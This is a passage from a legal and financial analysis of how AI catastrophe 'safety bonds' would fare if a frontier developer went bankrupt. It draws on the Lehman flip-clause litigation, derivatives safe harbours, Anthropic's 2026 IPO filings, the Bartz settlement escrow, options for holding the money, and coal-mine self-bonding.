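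If the insurer itself failed, the Bankruptcy Code wouldn't apply, because, as Grosshandler and colleagues explain, US insurers can't file under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 and go through state proceedings instead. State insurance law can also help victims when the insured company fails. New York law requires insurers to honour their policies when a customer becomes insolvent, and a court in the bankruptcy of MF Global's parent company found that this law overrides the Bankruptcy Code where the two conflict. A developer's victims might therefore get more from a well-drafted insurance policy than from a contract disguised as a swap.

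### How Lehman lost its place in the queue

Lehman's contracts with investors gave courts a chance to decide how much protection the exemption gives. In a simplified version, investors pay $100 million to a company that exists only for the deal. The company buys safe bonds with the money and promises to pay Lehman if certain borrowers default. A trustee holds the bonds as collateral for both Lehman and the investors.

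Suppose that when the deal ends, the company owes Lehman $60 million because many of the borrowers are expected to default. Lehman would normally take its $60 million first, leaving $40 million for the investors. But if Lehman had itself defaulted, a "flip" clause put the investors ahead of it, so they would take the whole $100 million and leave Lehman nothing.

Lehman defaulted, and its derivatives subsidiary went bankrupt on 3 October 2008. One group of these deals, the Dante programme, had raised $12.5 billion. When the investors claimed the collateral, Lehman objected that the clause had taken property from its creditors because it had gone bankrupt. English and American courts disagreed about whether this objection was valid.

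James Peck, a New York bankruptcy judge, ruled for Lehman in January 2010 because US law generally doesn't let a contract take away a company's rights when it goes bankrupt, and the trustee still held the collateral when the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Peck refused to apply the safe harbour because, as Cadwalader's *Lehman Court Finds Payment Priority Provision Is Unenforceable Ipso Facto Clause* (2010) explained, the flip clause was in a separate document from the swap. In his opinion, reproduced in Cleary Gottlieb's *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Holds CDO Provision Subordinating Swap Termination Payments to Lehman*, he acknowledged that the result was "directly at odds" with rulings by the English courts.

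The investors won in London the following year. English law also bans contracts that move a company's property out of its creditors' reach when it becomes insolvent. The UK Supreme Court held in *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011) that the ban doesn't apply to a commercially sensible deal made in good faith, unless one of its main purposes was to deprive creditors of property. The court also gave weight to the fact that the investors had, in substance, paid for the collateral, but it declined to make that a complete defence.

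In 2020 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, also ruled for investors. Lehman wanted back about $1 billion that trustees had paid out in 44 deals. The court held in *In re Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc.*, reproduced by FindLaw, that the safe harbour protected the payments even if the flip clauses would otherwise have been invalid. It reasoned that the flip clause was part of the swap agreement because the swap documents referred to it, that distributing the collateral was part of winding up the swap, and that the trustees were exercising a swap participant's rights. The court expressly rejected Peck's reading.

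The exemption was therefore worth about $1 billion to those investors, but it took them almost 12 years to be sure of it. Relying on a new and doubtful use of the same exemption to pay for an emergency would probably be unwise.

These cases also show a risk for AI bonds that use investors' money. The flip clause returned money to investors when the company they had been protecting failed. A similar clause in an AI catastrophe bond could repay investors when the developer went bankrupt, perhaps just after an accident. If the bond's terms counted as a swap agreement, the safe harbour might help investors enforce that clause against the victims. A regulator should check what happens to the money if the developer fails, especially if the bond is supposed to pay the developer first.

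The rules that Lehman invoked are less of a threat to a bond that pays because of harm. In an English case from 1873, described by Collins, two companies owed royalties to an inventor named Jeavons and had also lent him £12,500. Their agreement let them keep half the royalties towards repaying the loan, and all of the royalties if he went bankrupt. The court upheld the first arrangement but not the second, because the second applied only in bankruptcy. A safety bond should likewise give victims their rights from the beginning and release the money after an accident, whether or not the developer is solvent. It might still need an exemption from the automatic stay, but it wouldn't need permission to take the developer's property because of the bankruptcy.

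### Should Congress extend the exemption?

Congress could avoid these arguments over definitions by writing an exemption for safety bonds. California could require developers to post a bond, but only federal law could exempt it from the bankruptcy stay. Whether Congress should do so depends partly on whether the reasons for protecting derivatives were good and partly on whether they apply to people harmed by AI.

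Congress was mainly worried about contagion. If a bank can't end its trades with a bankrupt firm, it may lose so much while it waits that it fails too, endangering its own trading partners. Congress also worried about liquidity, because a firm waiting for money may be unable to pay its debts even if it will eventually recover everything. Both worries grew after 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed with a portfolio of about $1.4 trillion by notional amount. Giblin describes how the Federal Reserve brought the fund's creditors together to rescue it. US officials then recommended broader exemptions, and Congress gave their advice great weight in 2005.

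Franklin Edwards and Edward Morrison drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2005. They argued that if the fund had gone bankrupt, the exemptions would have let its many trading partners seize and sell collateral all at once, driving down prices for everybody. A stay might have calmed the market. The exemptions didn't prevent the 2008 crisis, when the government had to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion. But Giblin warns against treating bankruptcy law as the main reason for the rescues that year, so the crisis alone doesn't prove the exemptions made things worse.

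Edwards and Morrison thought the exemptions had a better defence. A company can usually replace a swap more easily than a factory, so ending its swaps does little damage to the business that the stay is meant to keep together.

Mark Roe argued in 2011 that the exemptions make a crisis more likely. A bank that can seize collateral immediately has less reason to check whether its trading partner is safe. The exemptions also encourage companies to borrow through exempt contracts, such as repos, instead of more stable long-term loans. In 2012, David Skeel and Thomas Jackson argued that bankruptcy law should treat derivatives and repos more like the ordinary contracts they resemble, but still give creditors quick access to collateral that is almost as good as cash.

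In Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke's 2015 model, derivatives help a company manage its risks, but paying derivatives creditors first shifts risk to lenders, who then charge more. This is inefficient in the model because the derivatives market could have borne the same risk more cheaply.

The fear of contagion is only a weak reason to exempt AI victims. Most people injured in an accident don't have trades to replace before prices move, and a delay in paying them wouldn't normally bring down a bank. A large cyberattack could be different if it left thousands of businesses short of cash at the same time. Even then, emergency government loans could reach them sooner than compensation from a bond, because someone would first have to work out how much each business had lost. The argument for speed is much stronger for money used to contain an accident, since engineers trying to shut down copies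 of a stolen model can't wait for a court to lift the stay.

Edwards and Morrison's defence applies more directly. A developer isn't allowed to spend the money in a safety bond, so it doesn't need that money to keep its business running, and taking government bonds from a custodian wouldn't shut down a data centre. Skeel and Jackson's approach also supports an exemption, since it would let creditors reach cash-like collateral quickly without protecting every contract labelled a swap.

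The critics' objections are much weaker when the creditors are accident victims. Future victims aren't inspecting the developer, so protecting them can't make them careless. They also can't spread the risk as a derivatives dealer can, so Bolton and Oehmke's argument partly supports protecting them. Roe's warning about changes in borrowing would still matter if Congress wrote the exemption too broadly. For example, a cloud computing company might describe an ordinary deposit from a developer as a safety bond to get ahead of other creditors. Congress could prevent this by capping the protected amount and covering only money that the law requires the developer to post and that can go only to victims or to containment.

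Such an exemption should also stop the bankruptcy estate from reclaiming, as a preference, money that a developer adds to the bond after an accident. Victims of an AI accident deserve that protection at least as much as derivatives creditors do, particularly if a regulator ordered the developer to add the money.

### Should victims rank ahead of lenders?

An exemption from the stay lets creditors collect sooner, but it doesn't necessarily change who gets paid first. Bebchuk and Fried objected that secured lending benefits a company and its bank at victims' expense, so they proposed weakening secured creditors' priority, either for part of every secured loan or only against creditors who can't adjust their terms.

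The table applies these ideas to the developer from earlier examples, which has $36 billion of assets. It owes $12 billion to secured banks, $4 billion to suppliers and $100 billion to victims. The table's amounts are in billions of dollars and ignore legal costs.

| Rule | Banks receive | Suppliers receive | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, with no bond | 12.00 | 0.92 | 23.08 |
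| The developer posts a $1 billion bond from its unpledged assets | 12.00 | 0.89 | 23.11 |
| Banks have priority for only 75% of their loans | 9.76 | 1.01 | 25.23 |
| Banks have priority over suppliers but not over victims | 4.97 | 0 | 31.03 |
| Victims rank ahead of everyone | 0 | 0 | 36.00 |

The $1 billion bond gives victims only about $30 million more in total, because they hold nearly all the unsecured claims and would have received most of the $1 billion anyway. The bond may still be useful if it pays them years earlier. But the large gains come at the banks' expense, and exempting the developer's own deposit from the stay wouldn't produce those gains.

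The bond does more for victims when the harm is small and the developer fails for another reason. Suppose a collapse in AI spending reduces the developer's assets to $14 billion, including the bond, and it owes victims $1 billion. Under present law, the banks take their $12 billion first, and victims and suppliers share the remaining $2 billion, each getting 40 cents on the dollar. If the bond belongs to the victims, they receive the full $1 billion instead of $400 million, and the suppliers' share falls to 25 cents on the dollar. This is closer to what collateral does for a derivatives trader, whose claim is usually a small part of what the failed firm owes.

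Lenders who would rank behind victims can reasonably reply that they can't predict the size of a future accident, so they can't tell how much of their collateral will be left. Under the rule in the fourth row, they would lose about $7 billion if the accident happened. If the chance of that is 1% a year, their expected loss is $70 million a year, and they would have to charge about 0.6 percentage points more in interest to cover it. They would probably charge more than that, or lend less, because the estimate is so uncertain. Developers that rely on borrowing to build data centres would find it harder to compete with Google, which can pay for more of its data centres without borrowing.

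Bebchuk and Fried would count some of that extra interest as a benefit, because the company would then be paying for a risk it had imposed on others. Banks might also charge safer developers less. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution halved the chance of an accident but was worth only $100 million to the developer. If banks noticed the improvement and cut their interest charges to match, the developer would save another $35 million, which still isn't enough to make it buy the precaution. The effect would be even smaller if banks, like the cyber insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff studied, couldn't tell which customers were safer.

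Lenders could also get around the rule by lending to a separate company that owned the data centre and rented it to the developer. The building and its chips would not be part of the developer's estate, so ranking first in that estate wouldn't give victims any claim to them. A bond of a fixed size would give lenders less reason to do this, because they would know in advance how much of the developer's money they couldn't reach. In the example, the banks are repaid in full even after the developer sets aside $1 billion, so they would have little reason to charge more. The suppliers would bear the cost, and small suppliers may have almost as little power to negotiate better terms as accident victims do.

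## What would happen to a safety bond in the developer's bankruptcy?

A creditor's share of a bankrupt company depends heavily on who else has a claim. The developers in the earlier examples owed money to banks and suppliers. A real frontier developer has more unusual creditors, and Anthropic described its own in its October and November 2026 filings to list its shares on the stock market.

### A frontier developer's creditors

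Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put its liquidity at $146.6 billion, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the money on hand at $131 billion. The lower figure is the better guide here, because lenders don't normally have to honour a credit line once the borrower files for bankruptcy.

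This is far more money than Anthropic had in 2025, when Trout thought it might manage a $20 billion liability only if its investors stayed confident. Anthropic could now pay that in cash, and could also pay for the $100 billion harm in the earlier examples, so it isn't judgment-proof against accidents of that size. But it hasn't reserved the cash for accident victims, and it has promised to spend several times as much on computing.

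Those promises come to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing deals that are not firm, because they depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow termination.

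Anthropic's customers have made no such promises and, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, can leave at any time. If revenue halved while costs stayed at the third quarter's $17.5 billion, Anthropic would lose about $9 billion a quarter and use up $131 billion in less than four years. This estimate is crude, since some of those costs weren't cash and Anthropic would surely cut others, but it shows how a developer could fail without any accident.

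Anthropic will owe most of the $895 billion only after suppliers provide the computing power. In a bankruptcy, a developer can "reject" contracts it no longer wants. The supplier then has an unsecured claim for what it lost, which is usually less than the contract price because it can rent the same capacity to somebody else. If a developer rejected contracts with $400 billion left to pay, and the suppliers could re-let the capacity for 85% of the price, they would claim $60 billion. If a slump in AI spending had halved the price, they would claim $200 billion. The Bankruptcy Code caps a landlord's claim for lost rent on a building but has no such cap for leased chips.

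Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of computing capacity, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the cost, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will accept notes in place of rent rather than lend cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the principal every quarter. A $10 billion note at 9% would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years if Anthropic neither repaid nor converted it. A noteholder is a creditor and ranks at least alongside accident victims, but ranks behind them after converting a note into shares.

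KSL also reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for the benefit of Broadcom, one of its suppliers, and may have to add more. A safety bond would require a frontier developer to do roughly the same for the public.

The developer's other assets may be worth much less to creditors than they appear. Leased chips belong to the lessor. The models could be extremely valuable, but a model that has just caused a disaster would be hard to sell, which is another case of wrong-way risk. Insurance wouldn't fill the gap either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has given uncapped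 indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. People holding those promises could also claim against the estate.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty might make the directors more willing to post a bond, but it doesn't give victims' claims higher priority in a bankruptcy.

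### Developers inside a larger group

Some of Anthropic's rivals are parts of much bigger companies. Google belongs to Alphabet, and SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). An AI accident is less likely to bankrupt a group with a profitable search engine or rocket business, but victims can't automatically claim against the whole group, because the law treats each company as a separate person. A parent company owes its subsidiary's debts only if it guaranteed them, was itself at fault, or abused the subsidiary so badly that a court ignores the separation.

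Suppose a parent company worth $2 trillion puts its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with $3 billion of assets. If the model causes $20 billion of damage, the victims may be able to recover only the subsidiary's $3 billion. A rule that exempted developers with rich parents from posting a bond would therefore need to require the parent to sign a guarantee.

Such a guarantee would also make it harder for the group to use bankruptcy to avoid liability. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talcum powder lawsuits into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy case in 2023. It found that the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress, largely because Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund it.

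A parent's guarantee is an unsecured promise, valuable while the parent is financially healthy but worth much less if the same event damages the whole group. A developer with no parent, like Anthropic, can't offer one, so the money has to come from the developer itself or from an outsider such as a bank or insurer.

### A real fund: Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic has already set aside more than $1 billion for authors who sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. It agreed in September 2025 to pay them $1.5 billion. The fund is a good example of how a developer can put money out of its own reach, although the harm was nothing like a catastrophe and Anthropic promised the money only after the event.

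The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic required Anthropic to pay $300 million when the court gave the settlement preliminary approval, $300 million on final approval, $450 million within a year of the preliminary approval, and another $450 million within two years of it. The last two payments earn interest at the three-month Treasury bill rate.

Anthropic's settlement money goes into an escrow account at an insured bank, on terms acceptable to both sides, and an outside administrator runs the account. The administrator may keep the money only in bank deposits, Treasury bills and other instruments backed by the US government. Treasury bills are safer for a fund of this size because deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Anthropic can't get any of the money back unless the settlement is terminated. If some authors don't cash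 their cheques, the administrator shares that money among the others or, if that isn't practical, gives it to an organisation the court approves.

The agreement also requires Anthropic to pay an instalment early if it raises at least $5 billion by selling preferred shares, or at least $10 billion in a stock market listing. By contrast, the Lloyds swap contract requires collateral after the bank's credit rating falls. A safety bond could follow the Anthropic agreement and require a top-up after each large fundraising round.

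By September 2026 the account held $1.075 billion, according to Bartz v. Anthropic's *Status Report* (2026). Anthropic paid the first $450 million instalment on 19 August, 30 days after final approval, the deadline the agreement sets for a company that has already raised a large round. The lawyers expected to send authors about $2,200 for each of 449,731 books by mid-November. The last $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic's listing raises enough.

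Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had gone bankrupt on 1 October 2026. The unpaid $450 million would have been an ordinary unsecured claim, and at 15 cents on the dollar, the authors would have received $67.5 million. The agreement's penalties for late payment include an extra nine percentage points of interest and immediate payment of everything outstanding after 90 days. These would have been almost useless, because any amount they added would also have been an unsecured claim, and interest on unsecured debts normally stops when the company files for bankruptcy.

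The money in the account would have been much safer, but not completely safe. Anthropic had paid $750 million of it since late July, within the 90 days before this hypothetical bankruptcy. The estate could have argued that these payments were preferences, because they went towards an existing debt. US law presumes that a company was insolvent during those 90 days, although creditors can rebut this. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was obviously solvent, so the authors could have rebutted the presumption. That would be harder if the developer had just caused a disaster, because it might actually be insolvent.

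Insurance didn't cover the full settlement either, as Sellers reported. The authors also had a big advantage over accident victims, because the parties could list the books.

### How much does protection matter?

Suppose a developer has $30 billion of assets, including a $5 billion safety bond. It owes $18 billion to secured lenders, whose collateral is its data centres and other property. It owes $60 billion to other creditors, mostly computing suppliers whose contracts it has rejected, and $20 billion to the victims of an accident.

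If the bond falls into the estate, the secured lenders take their $18 billion and leave $12 billion. The victims and the other creditors together claim $80 billion, so each gets 15 cents on the dollar, which comes to $3 billion for the victims.

If the bond is protected, the victims take the $5 billion first and are still owed $15 billion. The lenders take $18 billion of the estate's $25 billion. The remaining $7 billion pays about 9.3 cents on the dollar toward $75 billion of claims, so the victims get another $1.4 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The other creditors receive $5.6 billion instead of $9 billion, and their $3.4 billion loss equals the victims' gain.

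The table adds a third case, in which the developer posts nothing and a surety guarantees the $5 billion without taking collateral. Amounts are in billions of dollars, before legal costs.

| The bond | Secured lenders receive | Victims receive | Other creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's money, and it falls into the estate | 18.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| The developer's money, and it is protected | 18.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
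| A surety's money, with no collateral from the developer | 18.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

In the last row, the victims can claim the full $20 billion from the estate and also collect $5 billion from the surety, so long as they don't receive more than they are owed. The surety's own claim for repayment must wait until the victims are paid in full, which never happens here, so the surety loses $5 billion and nobody else is worse off. But few sureties would guarantee an AI developer on those terms. If the surety had demanded $5 billion of the developer's government bonds as collateral, the victims would get about $6.8 billion, and the other creditors would bear the cost again.

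For a bond made of the developer's own money, the victims' gain from protection follows a simple formula:

*gain = B × O/T × (T − N)/(T − B)*

*B* is the bond, *O* is what the other unsecured creditors are owed, *T* is the total of all unsecured claims including the victims', and *N* is what remains after the secured lenders are paid if the bond is in the estate. In this case the formula gives 5 × 60/80 × 68/75, or $3.4 billion.

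The important part is *O/T*, the other creditors' share of the unsecured claims. In the earlier example of a $100 billion harm, that share was under 4%, which is why the victims gained so little from a $1 billion bond. With commitments like Anthropic's, the other creditors could easily be owed more than the victims. If the slump described above raised the suppliers' claims to $200 billion, the victims here would get about $1.1 billion from an unprotected bond and $5.5 billion from a protected one. The case for legal protection is therefore much stronger with these huge computing contracts than in the simpler example.

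### Seven ways to hold the money

The bond's legal form largely determines which row of that table applies. US law treats the main options roughly as follows.

| Form | Does the money enter the estate? | Does the stay block payment? | Who loses if the holder or guarantor fails? | Who gets the remainder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve on the developer's books | Yes | Yes | No outsider holds anything | The developer's creditors |
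| Escrow | Usually only the developer's right to a refund | Usually not, but a dispute can delay it | Victims, if uninsured cash is lost | Usually the developer or its estate |
| Irrevocable trust | Only any right the developer kept | Usually not | Victims, if the trustee can't replace lost assets | Whoever the trust document names |
| Pledged account | Yes, but victims have first claim on it | Yes, until a court lifts it | The developer, then victims if it can't replace the loss | The developer or its estate |
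| Letter of credit | No | Usually not | Victims | The bank keeps what nobody draws |
| Surety bond | No | Usually not | Victims | The surety keeps what nobody claims |
| Statutory fund | No, once the developer has paid | No | Victims, unless the government adds money | The fund |

A reserve on the books is the weakest form of safety bond in a bankruptcy. When a company announces that it has "reserved" $5 billion for accidents, it has usually made an accounting entry showing that it expects to lose the money, and it can still spend the cash. Even a separate bank account with "victims' fund" in its name would normally belong to the bankruptcy estate. If the lenders have security over everything the company owns, the money would go to them first.

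Escrow works better because the developer has given up control of the money. The estate gets only what the developer had, a right to a refund if the conditions for paying victims are never met. This protection weakens if the developer can withdraw the money at will or decide for itself whether the conditions have been met. It also depends on whether the escrow agent is willing to pay over creditors' objections. If the victims' representative demands payment and the developer's creditors object, a careful agent will ask a court what to do, which will delay any payment to the victims.

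A trust would keep the money from the developer's creditors, as it did for Lehman's clients in London. It has to be irrevocable, since creditors can reach anything the developer could take back. The trustee should be independent, because a firm that holds the money itself can misuse it, as MF Global did when it used customers' money to cover its own cash needs. A private trust also generally needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, and nobody knows yet who the victims will be. Naming a public authority to receive the money for them would probably solve this problem.

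Congress has used trusts like this before. Under a 1984 law, American buyers of fresh fruit and vegetables hold the produce and the proceeds from it in trust for the sellers until the sellers are paid. If a buyer goes bankrupt, unpaid sellers come ahead of its bank. In *Begier v. IRS* (1990), an airline had collected taxes from its passengers and employees and paid them to the government shortly before it went bankrupt. The Supreme Court held that the bankruptcy trustee couldn't recover the payments as preferences, because the airline had held the money in a statutory trust and never owned it. A federal law could declare that a developer holds its required bond in trust from the day it falls due. The comparison is imperfect because the airline was passing on other people's taxes, while the developer would be setting aside its own money.

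A pledged account is the form of bond most like derivatives collateral, but without the derivatives safe harbours it is one of the weaker forms, because victims have to wait for a court to lift the stay. If the account contains cash, the bankrupt developer can ask the court for permission to spend it, provided that it gives the victims "adequate protection", such as a security interest in other assets, which might be ageing chips. A judge ought to be sceptical of that exchange, but the victims' representative would have to oppose it in court.

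A letter of credit is a bank's own promise to pay when someone presents the right documents. For a safety bond, the document could be a public authority's certificate that an accident has happened. The bank must pay even if the developer disputes its fault or has gone bankrupt, and courts usually allow the payment because the bank is spending its own money. This makes a letter of credit attractive for funding containment, which needs money within days.

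Letters of credit often run for a year at a time, though, and a bank might refuse to renew one just as the developer became more dangerous. If that happens, the terms should let the authority draw the whole amount and put it in a trust. If the bank fails, the victims become its creditors, and deposit insurance generally doesn't cover a letter that nobody has drawn on. A US national bank also generally can't lend one borrower more than 15% of its capital without collateral, and a letter of credit counts towards that limit, so a $5 billion letter would need a bank with more than $33 billion of capital, or several smaller banks sharing the risk.

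A surety also pays with its own money, but it can investigate first and raise any defence the developer could, such as that the model didn't cause the blackout. A bankruptcy court can temporarily halt lawsuits against a surety when they would disrupt the developer's reorganisation, but it can't make the halt permanent without the victims' consent. In the 2024 case of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a reorganisation plan can't release outsiders from victims' claims unless the victims agree. That ruling would also help victims pursue a developer's parent company. If the surety fails, the victims could go largely unpaid, since the state associations that protect customers of failed insurers generally exclude surety bonds.

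Under a statutory fund, developers pay fees to a public body, which compensates victims and then claims the money back from the responsible developer. Fees a developer has already paid are no longer its property. Unpaid fees are an ordinary claim against the bankruptcy estate, although they might have priority if the law makes them a tax. The fund can pay victims of any developer, including one that has disappeared. But it can run out of money, and a future legislature can spend it on something else.

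An irrevocable trust holding government bonds looks like the best way to set aside a developer's own money for compensation, ideally with a federal statute to support the trust. A letter of credit suits the smaller sum needed for containment. A pledge would be reasonable only if Congress also exempted it from the automatic stay.

### How other creditors could attack the bond

Even a bond in a good form could be challenged. The other creditors in the example stand to gain $3.4 billion by undoing it, enough to justify expensive litigation. They would look first at when the developer put the money in.

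Suppose the developer posts its $5 billion bond in 2027, when it is financially healthy and nobody has been hurt. On 1 March 2028, its model causes the accident. The regulator demands another $2 billion, which the developer pays into the trust on 15 March. If the developer files for bankruptcy on 1 May, 47 days after that payment, the estate can probably recover the $2 billion as a preference. The victims were already creditors when the developer paid, it was probably insolvent, and the payment gave them more than they would have received in a liquidation. If the developer instead files on 1 July, 108 days after the payment, the $2 billion falls outside the usual 90-day period for recovering preferences.

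The original $5 billion is safe from this challenge however soon the developer fails, because the developer owed the victims nothing when it posted the money. A bond should therefore grow on a schedule unrelated to accidents, such as with each funding round or new model. A bond that starts small and relies on emergency top-ups would be most open to challenge after an accident, when victims would need the money.

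A late top-up could be protected in three ways. If the developer's parent or an investor pays it directly, the estate loses nothing and has nothing to recover. A bank could issue a new letter of credit, but if the developer gave the bank new collateral for it, the estate might sue whoever benefited for the value of that collateral. The Bankruptcy Code also exempts most liens that arise automatically under a statute, so a law that gave victims a lien on whatever was in the bond account might protect later deposits too, though courts would have to decide whether the exemption covered those deposits.

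English law would be more favourable to the top-up. An English court can undo a preference only if the company was influenced by a desire to put the creditor in a better position, so a developer that paid because a regulator ordered it to would have a good defence. But the look-back period is six months, or two years when the creditor is connected with the company, so a voluntary top-up would stay at risk for longer.

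Fraudulent transfer law reaches further back, two years under federal law and often four under the state laws that trustees can also use. A bond that a solvent developer posts to obtain a licence should be safe, as long as the developer isn't trying to cheat its creditors. But if an insolvent developer voluntarily gave $5 billion to a trust for strangers, it would look as if it were giving away its creditors' money, even if the cause was good.

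In a corporate group, one subsidiary may own a data centre while another develops the model. If the owner pledges the data centre to secure the developer's bond, the owner's creditors can complain that it got nothing in return. It is safer for the developer to post its own assets, or for the group to document what the owner receives for the pledge.

Section 545 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate cancel a statutory lien that first takes effect when the debtor becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy. Without this rule, each state could change the federal order of payment to favour the creditors it preferred. A state therefore couldn't avoid tying up money by passing a law that gives victims a first lien on all a developer's assets from the day it becomes insolvent. A lien that takes effect when the developer gets its licence has a much better chance of surviving, provided that it would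 also bind somebody who bought the assets without knowing about the lien.

The last threat is that a new lender could gain first claim to the bond. A bankrupt company often needs to borrow to keep running, and nobody will lend to it without a strong claim to repayment. Under section 364 of the Code, a court can let a new lender rank ahead of existing secured creditors if the company can't borrow any other way and the existing creditors have adequate protection. A developer with $5 billion of government bonds in a pledged account would be tempted to offer them to the new lender as collateral. The victims' representative could object that hardly any substitute would protect the victims as well as the government bonds do, which seems a strong argument. The issue shouldn't arise with a trust or a letter of credit, because the court can grant liens only on property of the estate.

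Even before any bankruptcy, a developer might breach its existing loans by posting a pledged bond, because loan agreements often forbid the borrower to give anyone else security. Lenders with security over all the company's assets might also claim the account. Under New York law, a creditor with control of a securities account normally ranks ahead of one that has only filed a public notice, so a victims' trustee with a proper control agreement should have priority. Getting the lenders' written consent when the developer sets up the bond would still be simpler.

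### What can a regulator do after the filing?

The automatic stay has an exception that lets governments keep enforcing laws that protect the public. A regulator could order a bankrupt developer to shut down a dangerous model, secure its weights or admit inspectors. It could also sue for a penalty and have a court decide the amount, but it generally couldn't collect, because Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code only lets governments enforce judgments "other than a money judgment". The regulator would have to file a claim for the penalty like any other creditor.

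The distinction exists because Congress didn't want companies to escape safety laws by filing for bankruptcy. But when a government collects a debt, it takes money that would otherwise go to other creditors, which the stay is meant to prevent.

Many safety orders also require the developer to spend money. A developer told to track down copies of a stolen model, for example, has to pay engineers to do it. Courts tend to ask whether the regulator is trying to prevent future harm or to collect for harm already done. An order to guard the weights would almost certainly count as prevention, while an order to pay $2 billion to people harmed last month would count as collection.

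It is unclear whether a regulator could demand a bigger bond from a developer in bankruptcy. The regulator could argue that anyone running a frontier model must post a $5 billion bond, bankrupt or not, and that the rule protects future victims. This argument has some support, because a company that keeps operating in bankruptcy must obey state law like any other business. The other creditors would argue that the regulator was really trying to get more money for the victims of the last accident. Their case would be stronger if the new deposit could pay those victims, so a top-up after an accident should probably be available only to future victims.

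Threatening to revoke the developer's licence is also risky. Section 525 of the Code stops a government from revoking a licence solely because the holder is bankrupt or hasn't paid a debt that the bankruptcy can cancel. In 2003 the Supreme Court applied this rule against the Federal Communications Commission, which had cancelled the radio licences of NextWave, a bankrupt company, because it had missed payments for them. If an AI regulator let a developer pay for its bond in instalments and then cancelled its licence over a missed one, the developer would cite NextWave. The regulator would do better to require every developer to have a full bond in place as a condition of operating. Even then, the regulator would be wise to collect the whole amount before granting the licence.

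This power also depends on the developer wanting to stay in business. A company in Chapter 11 has a reason to comply because it needs its models to earn revenue, but a company in liquidation does not. Its staff may have left, and its weights may be on servers owned by an unpaid supplier. The regulator can order the trustee to keep the weights secure, and the cost would probably rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts as an expense of running the estate. But if the secured lenders have a claim on everything, there may be little money to pay such expenses. Regulators of mines and oil wells have often had this problem, holding valid clean-up orders against companies that couldn't afford to carry them out.

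## What happened when other industries had to post bonds?

US coal companies have to restore the land they mine. Since 1977 they have also had to provide security before they start digging, so that the government can do the work if they don't. Congress passed the 1977 law partly because earlier companies had left so many sites unrepaired. By September 2017, repairing those old mines had cost about $3.9 billion, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Several of the largest coal companies later went bankrupt, so the industry is a good test of whether required security works.

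### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The regulator estimates the cost of restoring the land, and the company provides security for that amount. It can buy a surety bond or hand over collateral such as cash or government bonds. Some states also accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise to pay. In a bankruptcy, a self-bond gives no more protection than a reserve on the company's books.

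A coal company could self-bond if it had a history of solvency and either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or US fixed assets of at least $20 million. It could promise up to 25% of its tangible US net worth in self-bonds. But a slump in coal prices would both reduce that net worth and make bankruptcy more likely.

When federal officials approved these rules in 1983, they thought some coal companies were very unlikely to fail, and they wanted states to be able to apply the rules without hiring financial experts. But Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) put their self-bonds at roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings, while the federal mining regulator's figure was about $2 billion. The rules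 also proved hard for states to apply. States had trouble enforcing the 25% limit because one state often didn't know what a company had promised another. They also assessed the subsidiary that applied for the self-bond, not the parent company that might take money out of it.

Wyoming decided in 2015 that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without doing so. The state could have tried to stop the mining, but a closed mine earns no money for its clean-up. Wyoming therefore let Alpha keep mining without valid security, in return for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement.

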